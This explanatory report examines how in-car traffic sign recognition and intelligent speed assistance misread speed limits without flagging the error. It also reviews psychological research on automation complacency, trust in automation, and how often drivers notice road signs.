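# Driver over-reliance on traffic sign recognition, and why its silent errors go unnoticed

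## How cars read traffic signs and where the reading goes wrong

Traffic sign recognition detects and reads road signs, usually through a camera behind the windscreen and often with the help of a digital map, and passes the result to the driver or the car. Most drivers see it as a small picture of a speed limit sign on the instrument panel. Many cars also read other signs, such as bans on overtaking or warnings of bends, but speed limits matter most here because the car can act on them. The true limit is the limit legally in force at a place, and the displayed limit is the one the car shows there. Problems arise when the two differ, the car does not indicate this, and the driver has come to depend on the display.

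Nearly every new car sold in the European Union now has some version of this function. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) made intelligent speed assistance (ISA) compulsory for new types of car, van, bus and lorry from 6 July 2022, and for all newly registered ones from 7 July 2024. ISA shows the speed limit it has determined and warns the driver, or restrains the vehicle, when the vehicle exceeds that limit. Drivers may switch the system off, but it turns back on each time they start the vehicle.

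### From the roadside to the dashboard

A sign 200 metres away can be as small as 10 by 10 pixels in the camera's image, according to Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*. A car at 100 km/h covers that distance in about seven seconds. Detection software marks the patch of the image that resembles a sign, and a classifier assigns it to a category, such as a speed limit of 70 or the end of a limit.

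The same sign appears in many successive frames, growing and sliding towards the edge of the picture, so tracking software links the sightings and compares the readings. Tracking is difficult because, as Lazar and colleagues explain, common trackers assume steady motion across the image, whereas a sign's apparent size and position change abruptly over the last tens of metres. A research system for roadworks, presented in *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026), accepts a limit only after tracking the sign for at least 15 frames with at least 80% of the readings in agreement. Such a rule filters out momentary misreadings but not an error that repeats in every frame.

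The car also uses its satellite position to look up the speed limit stored in its map, which can supply limits the camera cannot. *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems* (van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard, 2025) separates limits into three kinds. Explicit limits appear as a number on a sign. Implicit limits follow from a sign without a valid number, such as the start of a motorway or a struck-through 60. Conditional limits depend on the hour, the weather or the traffic. The map is most useful to the camera system for implicit limits. According to BMW, an i7 without a navigation system does not display the limits that come into force on entering a town.

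When a car's camera and map give different speed limits, the carmaker decides which one the car uses, according to Hana Stolařová, who leads the development of sign reading at the parts supplier Valeo. She was speaking to the Czech motoring site Auto.cz for *Jak funguje čtení značek v autě?* ("How does sign reading in a car work?"). Neither choice is safe everywhere. Giving the map priority means the car will miss a temporary limit that a road crew put up that morning, while giving the camera priority means the car will use whatever number the camera finds.

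*Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* (2010) describes an early set of software rules for choosing between the camera's speed limit and the map's. The program normally accepted a limit from the camera only if there was no supplementary plate beneath the sign, but once the car was in an exit lane, it accepted any lower limit. It switched to the map's value when the current limit was too old and no nearby road with a different limit could cause confusion. The camera and the map can also agree on a wrong limit, as they did on one test road, where the combined rules still arrived at the correct limit of 50.

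The software must also determine whether a sign applies to the car's lane, the type of vehicle, the time of day and the weather. Lazar and colleagues add a stage that estimates how much of a sign is hidden by other objects, whether it is readable and whether it is relevant to the road. They report that their full pipeline, which adds laser ranging to the camera, misses only 0.49% of signs, but that figure does not include signs that the software detects and applies wrongly. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical rules for intelligent speed assistance (ISA), does not require the system to account for a trailer, the time of day, the weather or the driver's age. A system that cannot account for such conditions defaults to the most common case.

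The car must make the limit available to the driver within two seconds of passing the sign, or about 55 metres at 100 km/h. This requirement applies to standard, undamaged, uncovered signs that stay in clear view for at least one second, without fog, heavy rain, snow or blinding sun. The limit then stays on the panel until another replaces it. It also reappears after the car is switched off and on again, unless the car can work out the limit afresh when it sets off, for instance from its map. The panel doesn't show how long ago the camera read the sign.

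### What the car does with the number

In the simplest arrangement the car shows the limit and the driver does everything else.

ISA adds a warning when the car exceeds the displayed limit. Under the European Commission's rules, a carmaker may, for example, make the displayed limit flash within 1.5 seconds, then add a sound or a vibrating accelerator pedal if the driver keeps speeding. This second stage starts after six seconds if the car is slightly over the limit and after three seconds if it is 30% over, and the sound may last no longer than five seconds. Instead of warning the driver, the car may cut engine power, which the driver can override by pressing the accelerator harder.

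Some cars also use the limit to set their own speed. Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead. Limit-linked cruise control takes the chosen speed from the displayed limit, with or without the driver's confirmation. Tesla's *Speed Assist* describes the version with confirmation, in which the driver touches the limit sign on the screen and the cruising speed changes to the limit plus any offset the driver has set. In *Traffic sign recognition and ISA*, the motoring journalist Schwarzer describes letting a BMW iX2 adopt limits automatically and finding it quite pleasant, since the car read nearly every sign correctly. Partial automation, which the engineering body SAE classes as Level 2, controls both steering and speed while the driver must supervise throughout.

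All of these functions use the displayed limit, so the effect of a misreading depends heavily on whether it is too high or too low. Suppose the true limit is 50 km/h and the car shows 30. A driver doing 50 hears a warning or feels the car slow down, and has a reason to look at the panel. If the car shows 90 instead, a driver doing 70 is well over the limit but hears no warning, and limit-linked cruise control may speed up towards 90. Drivers tend to notice a reading that is too low because the car's response is annoying, but a reading that is too high produces the same silence as a correct reading when the driver is within the limit.

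### Six ways to get the limit wrong

Manufacturers publish long lists of conditions that can cause errors. Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations* lists 29 in which the system may misread a sign, read it late or miss it, including low sun, spray from the vehicle ahead, a windscreen fogged on the inside, a heavy load in the boot and high speed. These lists don't show how often errors occur, but road tests can. In a Thatcham Research test reported in Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, three cars got between one in ten and one in four speed limit changes wrong.

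The simplest error is a missed sign. Schwarzer reported in 2024 that a Tesla Model Y did not recognise the signs at the entrance to towns, which in Germany normally lower the limit to 50 km/h. Unless the map supplies the new limit, the display keeps showing the one from the open road.

Software misreads numbers most often on electronic signs. The iX2, which otherwise did so well, failed on a variable sign above the motorway when the sun was low. Flicker can also cause problems, so the European Commission specifies that variable signs should refresh at least 1,000 times a second to let cameras capture the whole image. Software can also read the figures correctly but mistake the type of sign. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* lists the example of a minimum speed sign being mistaken for a maximum. Even a small design change can make software misclassify a sign. When Sweden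 redrew the running children on one of its warning signs, the camera software in Volvos classed the new picture as roadworks until the developers added it to their database, Stolařová told Auto.cz.

Cars sometimes detect a sign where there is none. Schwarzer describes cars that mistook a symbol on the tarpaulin of a lorry trailer for a speed limit, and Honda lists signboards and structures similar in colour or shape to traffic signs as possible causes of such errors.

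The most varied errors involve signs that the car reads correctly but applies wrongly. Honda and Kia both warn that a car staying on the main road may display the limit posted at an exit. Stickers on buses and lorries that state those vehicles' own maximum speed are another long-standing problem. On a demonstration drive in Prague with journalists from Auto.cz, Valeo's test car passed a bus at a stop and took the 100 on its sticker as the speed limit, although the car was in town. Stolařová could not explain the error on the spot, but after she worked on her laptop, it did not recur on the next run.

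Gantries with a separate limit for each lane cause a related problem. BMW states that the car displays the limit nearest to its lane and does not correct it after a lane change. It also states that when boards at a border list the country's general limits, the car may display them as if they applied at that spot. If a supplementary plate restricts an 80 km/h limit to wet weather, the limit does not apply on a dry day, even if the camera reads the 80 correctly. The car's information about itself can also be wrong. Polestar's *Road Sign Information limitations* states that some bicycle holders plugged into the trailer socket register as a trailer, and the panel may then show the wrong limit.

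Maps go out of date. Several Auto.cz staff drove new cars, including a Fiat Panda and an Audi Q7, on a stretch of the Czech D3 motorway with a 150 km/h limit, and the cars did not recognize it. Until recently the highest legal speed in the country was 130 km/h, and the cars' data did not yet include the change. The European Commission requires manufacturers to offer map updates at least once a year, free of charge for seven years. According to Schwarzer, many cars received new maps only every year and a half. Even with yearly updates, a new limit can be missing from a car's map for months.

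Finally, a car may keep showing a limit that has ended. A junction cancels a posted limit in the Czech Republic, but not in Germany or Austria. The software could use map data to detect that the car has passed a junction, but Auto.cz reports that manufacturers do not ask for this function, so Czech drivers hear warnings about limits that no longer apply. *Why does the speed limit recognition in your car keep getting it wrong*, an article on the news site OKDiario, describes a more extreme case in which a Citroën C5 Aircross kept showing a car park's 5 mph limit for more than three miles after leaving it.

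### Announced failures and silent ones

A car can report some of its own failures. The European Commission requires a constant warning light when a fault, such as dirt over the camera, keeps the system from working properly. If a sign is hidden, missing or ambiguous and no limit is available, the car must show a separate signal. It must also mark any assumed limit with a question mark. Mercedes-Benz says its cars show a dedicated symbol when they cannot determine the limit. In older Teslas, the sign may disappear and the warnings stop when the system is uncertain, according to Tesla's *How Speed Assist Works*. Drivers can easily overlook a blank space, but it does not show them a false limit.

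All of these signals depend on the car detecting that something is wrong. A silent perception error is a missed, misread or wrongly applied sign that the system does not recognise as an error and so does not report. The bus sticker in Prague is an example. The camera was clean and the figure on the sticker really was 100, so a test of image quality would have found no problem. Temporary glare falls between the two cases, because the Commission exempts it from the warning light even though low sun is the first item on Honda's list. OKDiario points out that even a dealer can connect diagnostic equipment to a car that shows wrong limits and find no failed part or error code.

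Up to and including partial automation, the driver is legally responsible for speeding even when the car displays the wrong limit. Handbooks in the EU must explain that the true limit takes precedence over anything the system shows, and that observing it remains the driver's responsibility. Tesla's *Intelligent Speed Assist* tells drivers not to rely on the function to determine the limit. Schwarzer explains that at SAE Level 3, where the car drives itself under defined conditions, the driver is not responsible while the system is driving.

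Drivers therefore have a duty to check the display, but because it is usually right, checking seems unnecessary. They can fail in this duty through over-reliance or automation complacency. Over-reliance is depending on a system more than its actual reliability warrants. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes call for, so that failures go unseen. A driver who glances at the display but still reads the signs is doing neither, and will notice when it wrongly shows the 100 from the bus, whereas someone who has stopped reading signs has only the display to go by.

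## Theories of why drivers stop checking a system that is usually right

Long before cars could read signs, psychologists described how people stop checking reliable machines, mostly in chemical plants and aircraft. Much of their work applies to a driver with a speed limit display, but some of it fits poorly because a driver can usually see the same sign as the camera.

### Watching for a fault that rarely comes

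Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked at plants where automation handled normal running and an operator watched for trouble and took over when it came. Laboratory studies had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm must do it. But someone must then notice when the alarm stops working, and an operator will not be watching an alarm that has worked acceptably for a long time. A classic remedy was to make operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

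ISA is an alarm of this kind, and usually only the driver is in a position to notice that its limit is wrong.

Bainbridge thought it a more serious irony that engineers install a control system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. A plant computer may process more variables, and faster, than anyone can follow, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Sign reading is different because most drivers can read a 30 sign as well as a camera can, so the question is why they would stop doing something so easy.

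However, the driver can easily check the display against the sign for only a few seconds. Once the sign is behind the car, the driver has to rely on memory. Bainbridge noted that people who run a process by hand keep a picture of its current state in their heads, and that this picture takes time to build. Some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over so they could build it. A driver who reads signs probably keeps track of the current limit in a similar way, while one who leaves the limit to the car may have nothing to check the display against when its number looks odd.

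Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can also "camouflage" a fault by compensating for its effects until the process is beyond control. She advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Silent perception errors are nearly the opposite of an obvious failure. Bainbridge rejected the idea of making a plant's computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting the system.

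### How unseen errors build trust

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Depending on the display, by contrast, is a behavior. According to slides published by the US National Academies, the correlation between trust and dependence is positive but often low. A driver who says they distrust the display may therefore still have stopped reading signs.

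Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. A driver could know how often the car is right overall and still trust it too much at roadworks, where the map is out of date, or on a motorway at sunset. Lee and See say trust has high specificity when it follows such differences in capability between functions and from moment to moment. They use "resolution" for how finely trust separates good automation from poor. A driver with low resolution would trust a car that gets one speed limit change in ten wrong about as much as a car that gets one in a hundred wrong.

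Trust is hard to correct because it reinforces itself. Lee and See explain that people may watch highly trusted automation less, so their trust can keep growing even if faults occur now and then. As a hypothetical example, suppose a car meets 1,000 speed limit changes and gets 100 of them wrong, the error rate of the best car in the Thatcham Research test. If the driver notices only 15 of those errors, the car seems to be wrong 1.5% of the time instead of 10%, so the driver's trust may match their experience and still be far too high.

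Errors that people notice lower their trust, but often only temporarily. In work that Lee and See review, a fault had its largest effect immediately, and the effect then faded roughly exponentially. An equation of this form accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in how much operators used the automation. Silent errors don't lower trust, because drivers don't notice them.

Trust seems to drop steeply once reliability falls below some level, but the estimates of that level that Lee and See collect range from 60% to 90%, depending on the system. The reliability of the cars in the Thatcham Research test falls within that range, so the estimates don't show whether their drivers would keep trusting the display.

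The display is probably most useful on the roads where its errors are hardest to notice. Lee and See cite a study of a navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. The same may well hold for speed limits. A commuter who knows that the limit past the school is 30 will notice when the display shows 50, but a tourist doesn't know the limit.

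Drivers can judge the reliability of sign recognition more easily than that of automatic control. When automation only gathers information, people can check its output against the raw data without relying on it, but they learn how automatic control behaves only by handing control to it. A driver who compared every sign with the panel during the first month with a new car could make a fair estimate of how often the system is wrong, at least for the roads and weather of that month.

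### Where the attention goes

A driver can also doubt the display and still fail to check it because something else needs attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. In the experiments that Lee and See review, people whose only task is to monitor detect almost all failures.

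Driving nearly always involves competing tasks. Drivers who neglect the steering at a busy junction notice at once, but they may never notice that they failed to compare the panel with a sign. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) adopts Parasuraman and Manzey's view that complacency involves a shift of attention towards the manual task, which may be rational when the automation is highly reliable. If so, a driver who misses a wrong limit is not necessarily lazy or careless, and may have been watching a cyclist.

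Researchers had usually treated complacency separately from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for oneself. Parasuraman and Manzey explain both in terms of attention. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish them by the kind of error the automation makes, with incorrect advice triggering automation bias and missing advice reflecting complacency. A driver who relied on a sign misread as 80 would then show automation bias, and one who overlooked a sign the camera had missed would show complacency. The distinction blurs on a speed limit display because the old limit stays on the panel after a missed sign, so the driver sees outdated advice rather than none.

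Young and Stanton start from the opposite condition, too little work, and propose in *Attention and automation* that attentional capacity shrinks when workload falls. An underloaded driver would then have less attention to give when something goes wrong. If competition for attention is the main cause, drivers should overlook wrong limits mostly in busy traffic, but if shrinking capacity is, they should overlook more of them on an empty motorway with the car controlling the speed. Reading speed limits takes little effort, so a display that does it for drivers can hardly leave them underloaded. The theory looks more relevant to limit-linked cruise control and partial automation, which take over much more of the work.

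### Why the dangerous errors are quiet

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when a warning system signals, from reliance, which is assuming all is well when it is quiet. His example was a simplified cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot complies by acting on the warning, and relies on the system by taking no precautions while there is no warning. The distinction emerged from an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), in which people made less than optimal use of a warning system whether or not its warnings were valid.

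A driver is speeding when the car exceeds the true speed limit, but a warning sounds only when the car exceeds the displayed limit.

| L | D | v | Is the driver speeding? | Warning | What the driver can notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 48 | No | None | Nothing, and nothing is wrong |
| 30 | 30 | 48 | Yes, by 18 | Yes | A correct warning |
| 30 | 50 | 48 | Yes, by 18 | None | Nothing |
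| 30 | 50 | 55 | Yes, by 25 | Yes | A warning for being 5 over |
| 50 | 30 | 48 | No | Yes | A false warning |
| 50 | 30 | 28 | No | None | Nothing, though the display is wrong |

In the third row, where L = 30, D = 50 and v = 48, the car has about two and a half times the kinetic energy it would have at 30, but the driver hears no warning. In the fifth row, the two limits are reversed, so a driver doing 48 is within the law but gets a warning. In general, a speeding driver gets no warning when v is above L but no higher than D, and a driver within the limit gets a false warning when v is above D but no higher than L.

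A driver can notice a false warning without recognising that it is false. One who still reads signs will dismiss it, but one who has stopped reading them may comply and slow to 30, which wastes time and may surprise the driver behind. In the fourth row, a driver doing 55 hears a warning for being 10% over the displayed limit when the car is 83% over the true one. A driver who then slows to 50 will think they are within the limit.

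With limit-linked cruise control, the driver can feel some sign recognition errors, because a misread number makes the car slow down or speed up. But when the camera misses a reduction from 50 to 30, the set speed stays at 50 and the car continues with no sound or change in speed. Someone driving without cruise control might slow down anyway because the street had narrowed or there were children on the pavement, whereas a driver using it has to decide to intervene. According to slides published by NASA, a higher degree of automation generally brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails.

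Some dangerous errors are obvious, such as when a car slows unexpectedly on a motorway because the system falsely detected a 30 limit. But the errors that cause speeding mostly give the driver no signal.

Silence is also usually right, even with a mediocre system, as long as the driver is within the limit most of the time. Imagine 100 moments taken at random from a drive, with the driver speeding in 10 of them. The car gives a warning in 8 of those 10 and two false warnings in the other 90. It is then silent in 90 moments, and in 88 of these the driver really is within the limit. So silence is right 98% of the time, although the car failed to warn in a fifth of the cases of speeding. The warnings are right 80% of the time. On Meyer's analysis, reliance should follow the 98% and compliance the 80%, which means that even a driver who responded to this car exactly as the analysis prescribes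 would rely on its silence more than on its warnings. (People do not keep the two responses entirely separate. In some experiments false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance.)

### When a look is worth its cost

If a system's silence is nearly always right, drivers may be reasonable not to check it. According to Lee and See, the psychologist Neville Moray suggested that operators who miss failures may be monitoring optimally, balancing the effort of monitoring against the probability of a failure.

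For a single sign the balance can take a simple form. Let p be the chance that the displayed limit is wrong, C the cost of failing to notice the error, and k the cost of a look. The driver should look when

p × C > k.

The cost k is small but not zero, because a driver who is comparing a sign with the panel is not watching the traffic.

Suppose a look takes 1 unit of effort and an unnoticed wrong limit does harm equivalent to 50 units. These numbers are invented, and only their ratio matters. Looking is worthwhile when p, the chance that the displayed limit is wrong, is above 1/50, or 2%. If a car gets one change of limit in ten wrong, a look prevents 5 units of harm on average, so the driver should look every time. If it gets one in a hundred wrong, a look prevents only half a unit of harm and isn't worth the effort. Over 1,000 changes of limit at this lower error rate, never looking would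 result in 10 × 50 = 500 units of harm, while always looking would take 1,000 units of effort.

Drivers can therefore miss more errors in the better car. Over those 1,000 changes, a driver who looks every time catches all 100 of the poorer car's errors, while a driver who follows the rule misses all 10 of the better car's. This assumes that a look always reveals the error, which is optimistic. If a lorry or a hedge hides the sign half the time, a look reveals only half the errors, and the threshold rises from 2% to 4%.

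The rule also assumes that the driver knows p. The driver in the earlier example, who noticed 15 of 100 errors, would estimate p at 1.5% and stop checking. But p is actually 10%, which is high enough that the rule requires checking every sign. Once the driver stopped checking, they would notice even fewer errors and lower their estimate further.

It is also unclear whose losses C should include. The driver pays the fine, but a pedestrian may suffer far greater harm. If counting harm to other people raises C from 50 to 500 units, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and looking is worthwhile even with the car that errs once in a hundred. A driver who counts only fines and a town council that also counts harm to pedestrians could therefore apply the same rule to the same car and disagree about whether the driver should check.

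Because p varies from place to place, the best policy is probably to check selectively. Checking only at roadworks, at motorway exits and on entering towns would eliminate most of the checks and could still catch a large share of the errors. This would be Lee and See's specificity applied to driving. Drivers don't work this out while driving. Lee and See note that even experts seldom calculate consciously when they decide, and they describe trust as something people feel as well as think about. The rule is a standard for judging how much drivers check, not a description of how they think.

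### The dispute over complacency

Moray argues that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even someone who checks at the best possible rate will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have checked and then show that they checked less. By the numbers above, a driver of the better car who never checks is not complacent, despite missing all 10 of its errors. A driver of the poorer car who checks only every other sign is complacent, even on a day when the car makes no mistakes. Merritt and colleagues also find it somewhat circular to infer complacency only from a missed error.

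The standard is hard to apply to real driving because it requires knowing the car's error rate for the kind of sign in question and agreeing on C, which is partly a moral question.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, doubted that complacency was a concept worth keeping, and used it as their main example of a folk model. They argued that it substitutes one label for another, whereas a scientific explanation would break a large idea into parts that researchers can measure. They also argued that it is unfalsifiable and easily stretched to situations it was never meant to cover. It is circular, for instance, to say that a speeding driver failed to notice that the displayed limit was wrong because of complacency, when the evidence for complacency is that same failure. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers pay less attention to inferred states of mind and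 more to what people do.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) have since broadened their criticism in *The ironies of human factors*, objecting to the common view of people as components of a work system. They trace this mechanical analogy back at least to Newton. A rule that relies on the driver to catch every wrong speed limit is open to this objection. It gives the driver the sort of inspection task that Bainbridge thought people could not perform.

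Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to this line of criticism in 2008, defending the concepts of trust, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them). They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, and can distinguish them from performance. They cited a large body of experiments and rejected the claim that the concepts cannot be falsified. Critics have answered that a large body of experiments proves little when the concepts themselves prompted the experiments. Complacency was not one of the three concepts, so the defence covers it only by extension.

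Measuring checking directly gives the concept stronger support. Merritt and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Where operators look can be measured separately from what they miss, so the results could have contradicted the explanation, which is therefore no longer circular.

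The idea that complacency is a personality trait has weaker support. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53% of failures and low scorers only 19%, the opposite of what the questionnaire's name suggests. Merritt and colleagues wrote new questions about attitudes to monitoring and tested them on 475 people online. People who scored higher on complacency expected to check less often (r = −0.42). But they were describing what they would do in imagined situations, and drivers may check much less often than they expect to.

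Dekker and Hollnagel's advice is easy to follow for traffic signs. Researchers can record whether drivers look at a sign, whether they notice when the panel shows something different, and how fast they then drive, without using the word "complacency". The word is useful for making the further claim that drivers should have looked more often, but anyone who makes that claim has to provide the error rate and the consequences that support it.

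## Studies of how often drivers notice signs without help

Decades before cars could read signs, researchers recorded whether drivers noticed them, which is roughly what Dekker and Hollnagel recommend. These studies show how many signs drivers notice without assistance. The figures vary widely, partly because some researchers asked drivers what they remembered while others tracked their eyes, and neither method measures noticing directly.

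### Stopping drivers to ask

The simplest method is to stop drivers just after a sign and ask what it was. Johansson and Rumar reported in 1966 that 47% of drivers had registered the sign, averaged over five signs and about 1,000 drivers. On a 105-mile journey in ideal conditions, five people who were looking for signs recorded about 90% of those they passed, so most were probably easy enough to see.

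Johansson and Backlund followed this up in 1970 with more than 5,000 drivers on a Swedish highway. According to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Control Device Conspicuity* (2013), they tested six signs at the same spot, just before a bend that hid the roadblock. About a minute after the sign, an interviewer asked each driver what it had been, and named the sign as a prompt if the driver could not answer. The share of correct answers was 76% for the speed limit sign, 66% for a police control sign, 62% for an animal warning, 55% for broken pavement, 29% for a general danger sign and 26% for a pedestrian crossing. Johansson and Backlund concluded that road signs largely fail in their purpose, but also that drivers register the signs that matter to them.

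Shinar and Drory got much lower figures in Israel, at an army checkpoint 90 km from the nearest town. Drivers recalled warning signs 4.5% of the time by day and 16.5% at night. They may not have needed the warnings by day, when they could see the road ahead, but reflective signs also stand out more in the dark.

The figures for speed limits are higher than these. Interviewers asked drivers what the limit was at four sites where it was 30 or 40 mph, and 74% answered correctly, close to Johansson and Backlund's 76%.

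A driver who cannot name a sign may have seen it and forgotten it. In rural Finland, Luoma compared drivers' recall about two seconds after a sign with their recall about 49 seconds after it. Recall of an animal warning fell from 71% to 31%, so forgetting could account for more than half of the failures in a delayed interview. Recall of a speed limit sign was 94% at both delays. Drivers slowed by about 10 km/h at the speed limit sign and 2 km/h at the animal warning, whether or not they could recall the sign.

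Ilse Harms found something similar in her doctoral research, summarised in the University of Groningen's *In traffic we see more than we think* (2021). Drivers followed a diversion sign on a motorway but had no recollection of it immediately afterwards. Memory questions therefore understate how many signs influence drivers. But a driver who has slowed down without knowing why cannot tell that the panel shows 80 when the sign showed 50. Conscious recall is probably the more relevant measure of whether drivers can catch a wrong display.

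Memory questions can also overstate what drivers saw. Some of Johansson and Backlund's drivers only had to agree that they had passed the sign the interviewer named. Reviewing earlier work, Charlton (2023) notes in *Adaptation to Speed Limit Changes* that false memories of a drive are most common for typical objects, such as speed signs.

### Following drivers' eyes

Eye trackers record where drivers look without relying on their memory, and in most of the studies that used them on real roads, drivers looked at only a minority of signs. In *Looking behavior for vertical road signs* (Costa, Simone and colleagues, 2014), 22 people drove an 8.34 km route with 75 signs. They looked at 25% of the signs, and at the end they could mark only 7% on a map. In *Looking behavior to vertical road signs on rural roads* (Shoman, Simone and Vignali, 2018), 15 drivers passed 277 signs and looked at 24% of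 them.

The most recent of these studies, *Road Signs Perception* by Bucsuházy, Belák and colleagues, tracked the eyes of 16 men driving unfamiliar routes in and around Brno and Vyškov in the Czech Republic. The men looked at 10–20% of signs by day and 20–30% of most types at night. They looked at 21% of speed limit signs, among the highest rates for any type. They knew that the researchers were monitoring their eyes, so they may have looked at signs more than usual.

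People can read a speed limit sign without looking straight at it. In a laboratory test, the Federal Highway Administration found that people could identify speed limit signs with over 80% accuracy while looking 9 degrees away from them. It also ran a test on real roads around Washington, DC, in which 17 drivers had to identify signs within about two seconds of passing them. They gave the correct speed limit about 80% of the time, whether or not the eye tracker had recorded a look at the sign. The researchers chose places where the limit had just changed or the driver had just joined the road, and where the road looked much as it had before, but they still could not rule out that some drivers had worked out the limit from their surroundings.

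That 80% is probably too high for ordinary driving. Another nine drivers took the same route without being questioned and looked at only about 20% of speed limit signs. Across speed limit and warning signs, the drivers who expected questions looked about twice as often as these nine. Asking drivers what the limit is puts them on alert for the next sign, so the figure for an unprompted driver remains uncertain.

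Drivers can look at a sign without noticing it. In one of Luoma's studies, 62% of drivers looked at a sign warning of a pedestrian crossing, but only 8% could say anything about it moments later.

Drivers also have little time to notice a sign. In *Fixation distance and fixation duration to vertical road signs*, Costa, Simone and colleagues (2018) found that drivers typically first looked at a sign from 51 metres away, for 137 milliseconds. The drive appears to be the same one as in their earlier paper. At 50 km/h a car covers 51 metres in under four seconds, and at 90 km/h in about two. People in a separate test identified signs with 75% accuracy after seeing them for 35 milliseconds, so a short look can be enough, but a driver who spends those few seconds watching a cyclist may not look at the sign at all.

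### Familiar roads and changed signs

Most everyday driving is on familiar roads, where rereading a sign gives the driver no new information unless it has changed. Martens and Fox (2007), in *Do familiarity and expectations change perception?*, had people drive the same route in a simulator 24 times over several days. Their glances at the signs became shorter, but they remembered the signs better. On the last drive, they had to give way at a junction where they had always had priority. The drivers looked at the new sign, but only two of the 12 responded, both after crossing the new road markings.

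Glances at signs also became shorter outside the simulator. Martens's *The Danger of Incorrect Expectations in Driving* describes a study in which people drove a real 18 km road 12 times over three days and looked at signs for less time as they got to know the road.

Expectations can also come from the look of a road the driver has never seen. In another of Martens' simulator experiments, an ordinary road became a no-entry road after 19 drives. It still looked like a road drivers could enter, and some did. Varying the earlier drives made no difference, and people made the same mistake when the no-entry sign was there on their first drive. A wide, straight road with a 30 km/h limit may mislead drivers in the same way.

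A changed speed limit is probably harder to spot than most changes. In *Change detection in traffic*, Martens (2011) showed 131 people films of six drives round the same block and told them to look for a change. They noticed a changed sign more often when the new sign differed more from the old one or did not fit the scene. Changing a 50 to a 30 alters one digit but keeps the sign's shape and colour, and either number would look normal on many streets.

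The longest of these experiments lasted three months. Charlton and Starkey (2012), in *Does Familiarity breed inattention?*, paid 29 people to drive a simulated rural road in New Zealand over 20 sessions and to report anything interesting, unusual or hazardous. In three of the sessions, they changed some features of the road without warning.

| Change | Reported in session 3 | Session 12 | Session 19 |
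|---|---|---|---|
| New warning sign | 41% | 35% | 21% |
| Centre line missing for 160 m | 83% | 88% | 92% |
| Edge line missing for 160 m | 48% | 69% | 83% |
| Police car added | 62% | 69% | 63% |

The new sign was different each time (a horse and rider, then children, then a pedestrian), so the decline could partly reflect differences between the signs. Familiarity with the road is a more likely explanation, because in a comparison group of 30 people who drove the road in a single session, 63% reported the pedestrian sign, three times the share among those who knew the road well. Some drivers may have seen a sign but not thought it worth reporting.

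The drivers became better at noticing missing lines, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention. By the fifth or sixth session they were volunteering that they were driving "on autopilot". Charlton and Starkey explain this with a model in which a conscious process handles what is new or difficult, while an unconscious one compares the road with stored patterns and triggers attention when something important doesn't match. In this model, practice tunes the unconscious process to the cues a driver uses constantly, such as lane markings. A sign plays no part in keeping the car on the road, so a new one may not trigger attention. This would also explain how drivers can ignore unimportant signs without first consciously reading them.

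Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else. In the best-known demonstration, many people counting basketball passes fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the players.

Only one of these experiments tested a changed speed limit. Harms and Brookhuis (2016), in *Dynamic traffic management on a familiar road*, had 24 people drive a simulated route 19 times on five days. Part of the route was a motorway with electronic speed limit signs above every lane. On the last drive, four of eight consecutive signs showed 100 km/h instead of 80, and 58.3% of the drivers did not notice the change.

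Harms and Brookhuis had expected only 6.25% to miss the change by chance. That is the result if a driver has an even chance of missing each of the four signs, independently of the others:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625.

If the misses were independent, each sign would have to go unnoticed about 87% of the time for 58.3% of drivers to miss all four (0.874⁴ ≈ 0.583). The misses were more likely connected. According to Harms and Brookhuis, the drivers saw the 80 they expected to see, and a driver who expects 80 at the first sign probably still expects it at the fourth.

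The speed limit had increased, so drivers who missed the change lost a little time and broke no law. Harms and Brookhuis point out that missing a change from 100 to 80 would have made them speed without meaning to. Drivers might notice a reduction more often because it matters more to them, but this experiment did not test that.

### What is left after the sign

When a car drifts towards the edge of its lane, the driver can see the line getting closer and has several moments to react. But once the car has passed a missed speed limit sign, the road looks the same as if the sign had never been there and driving at the old speed feels no different, so the driver has no similar cue to react to.

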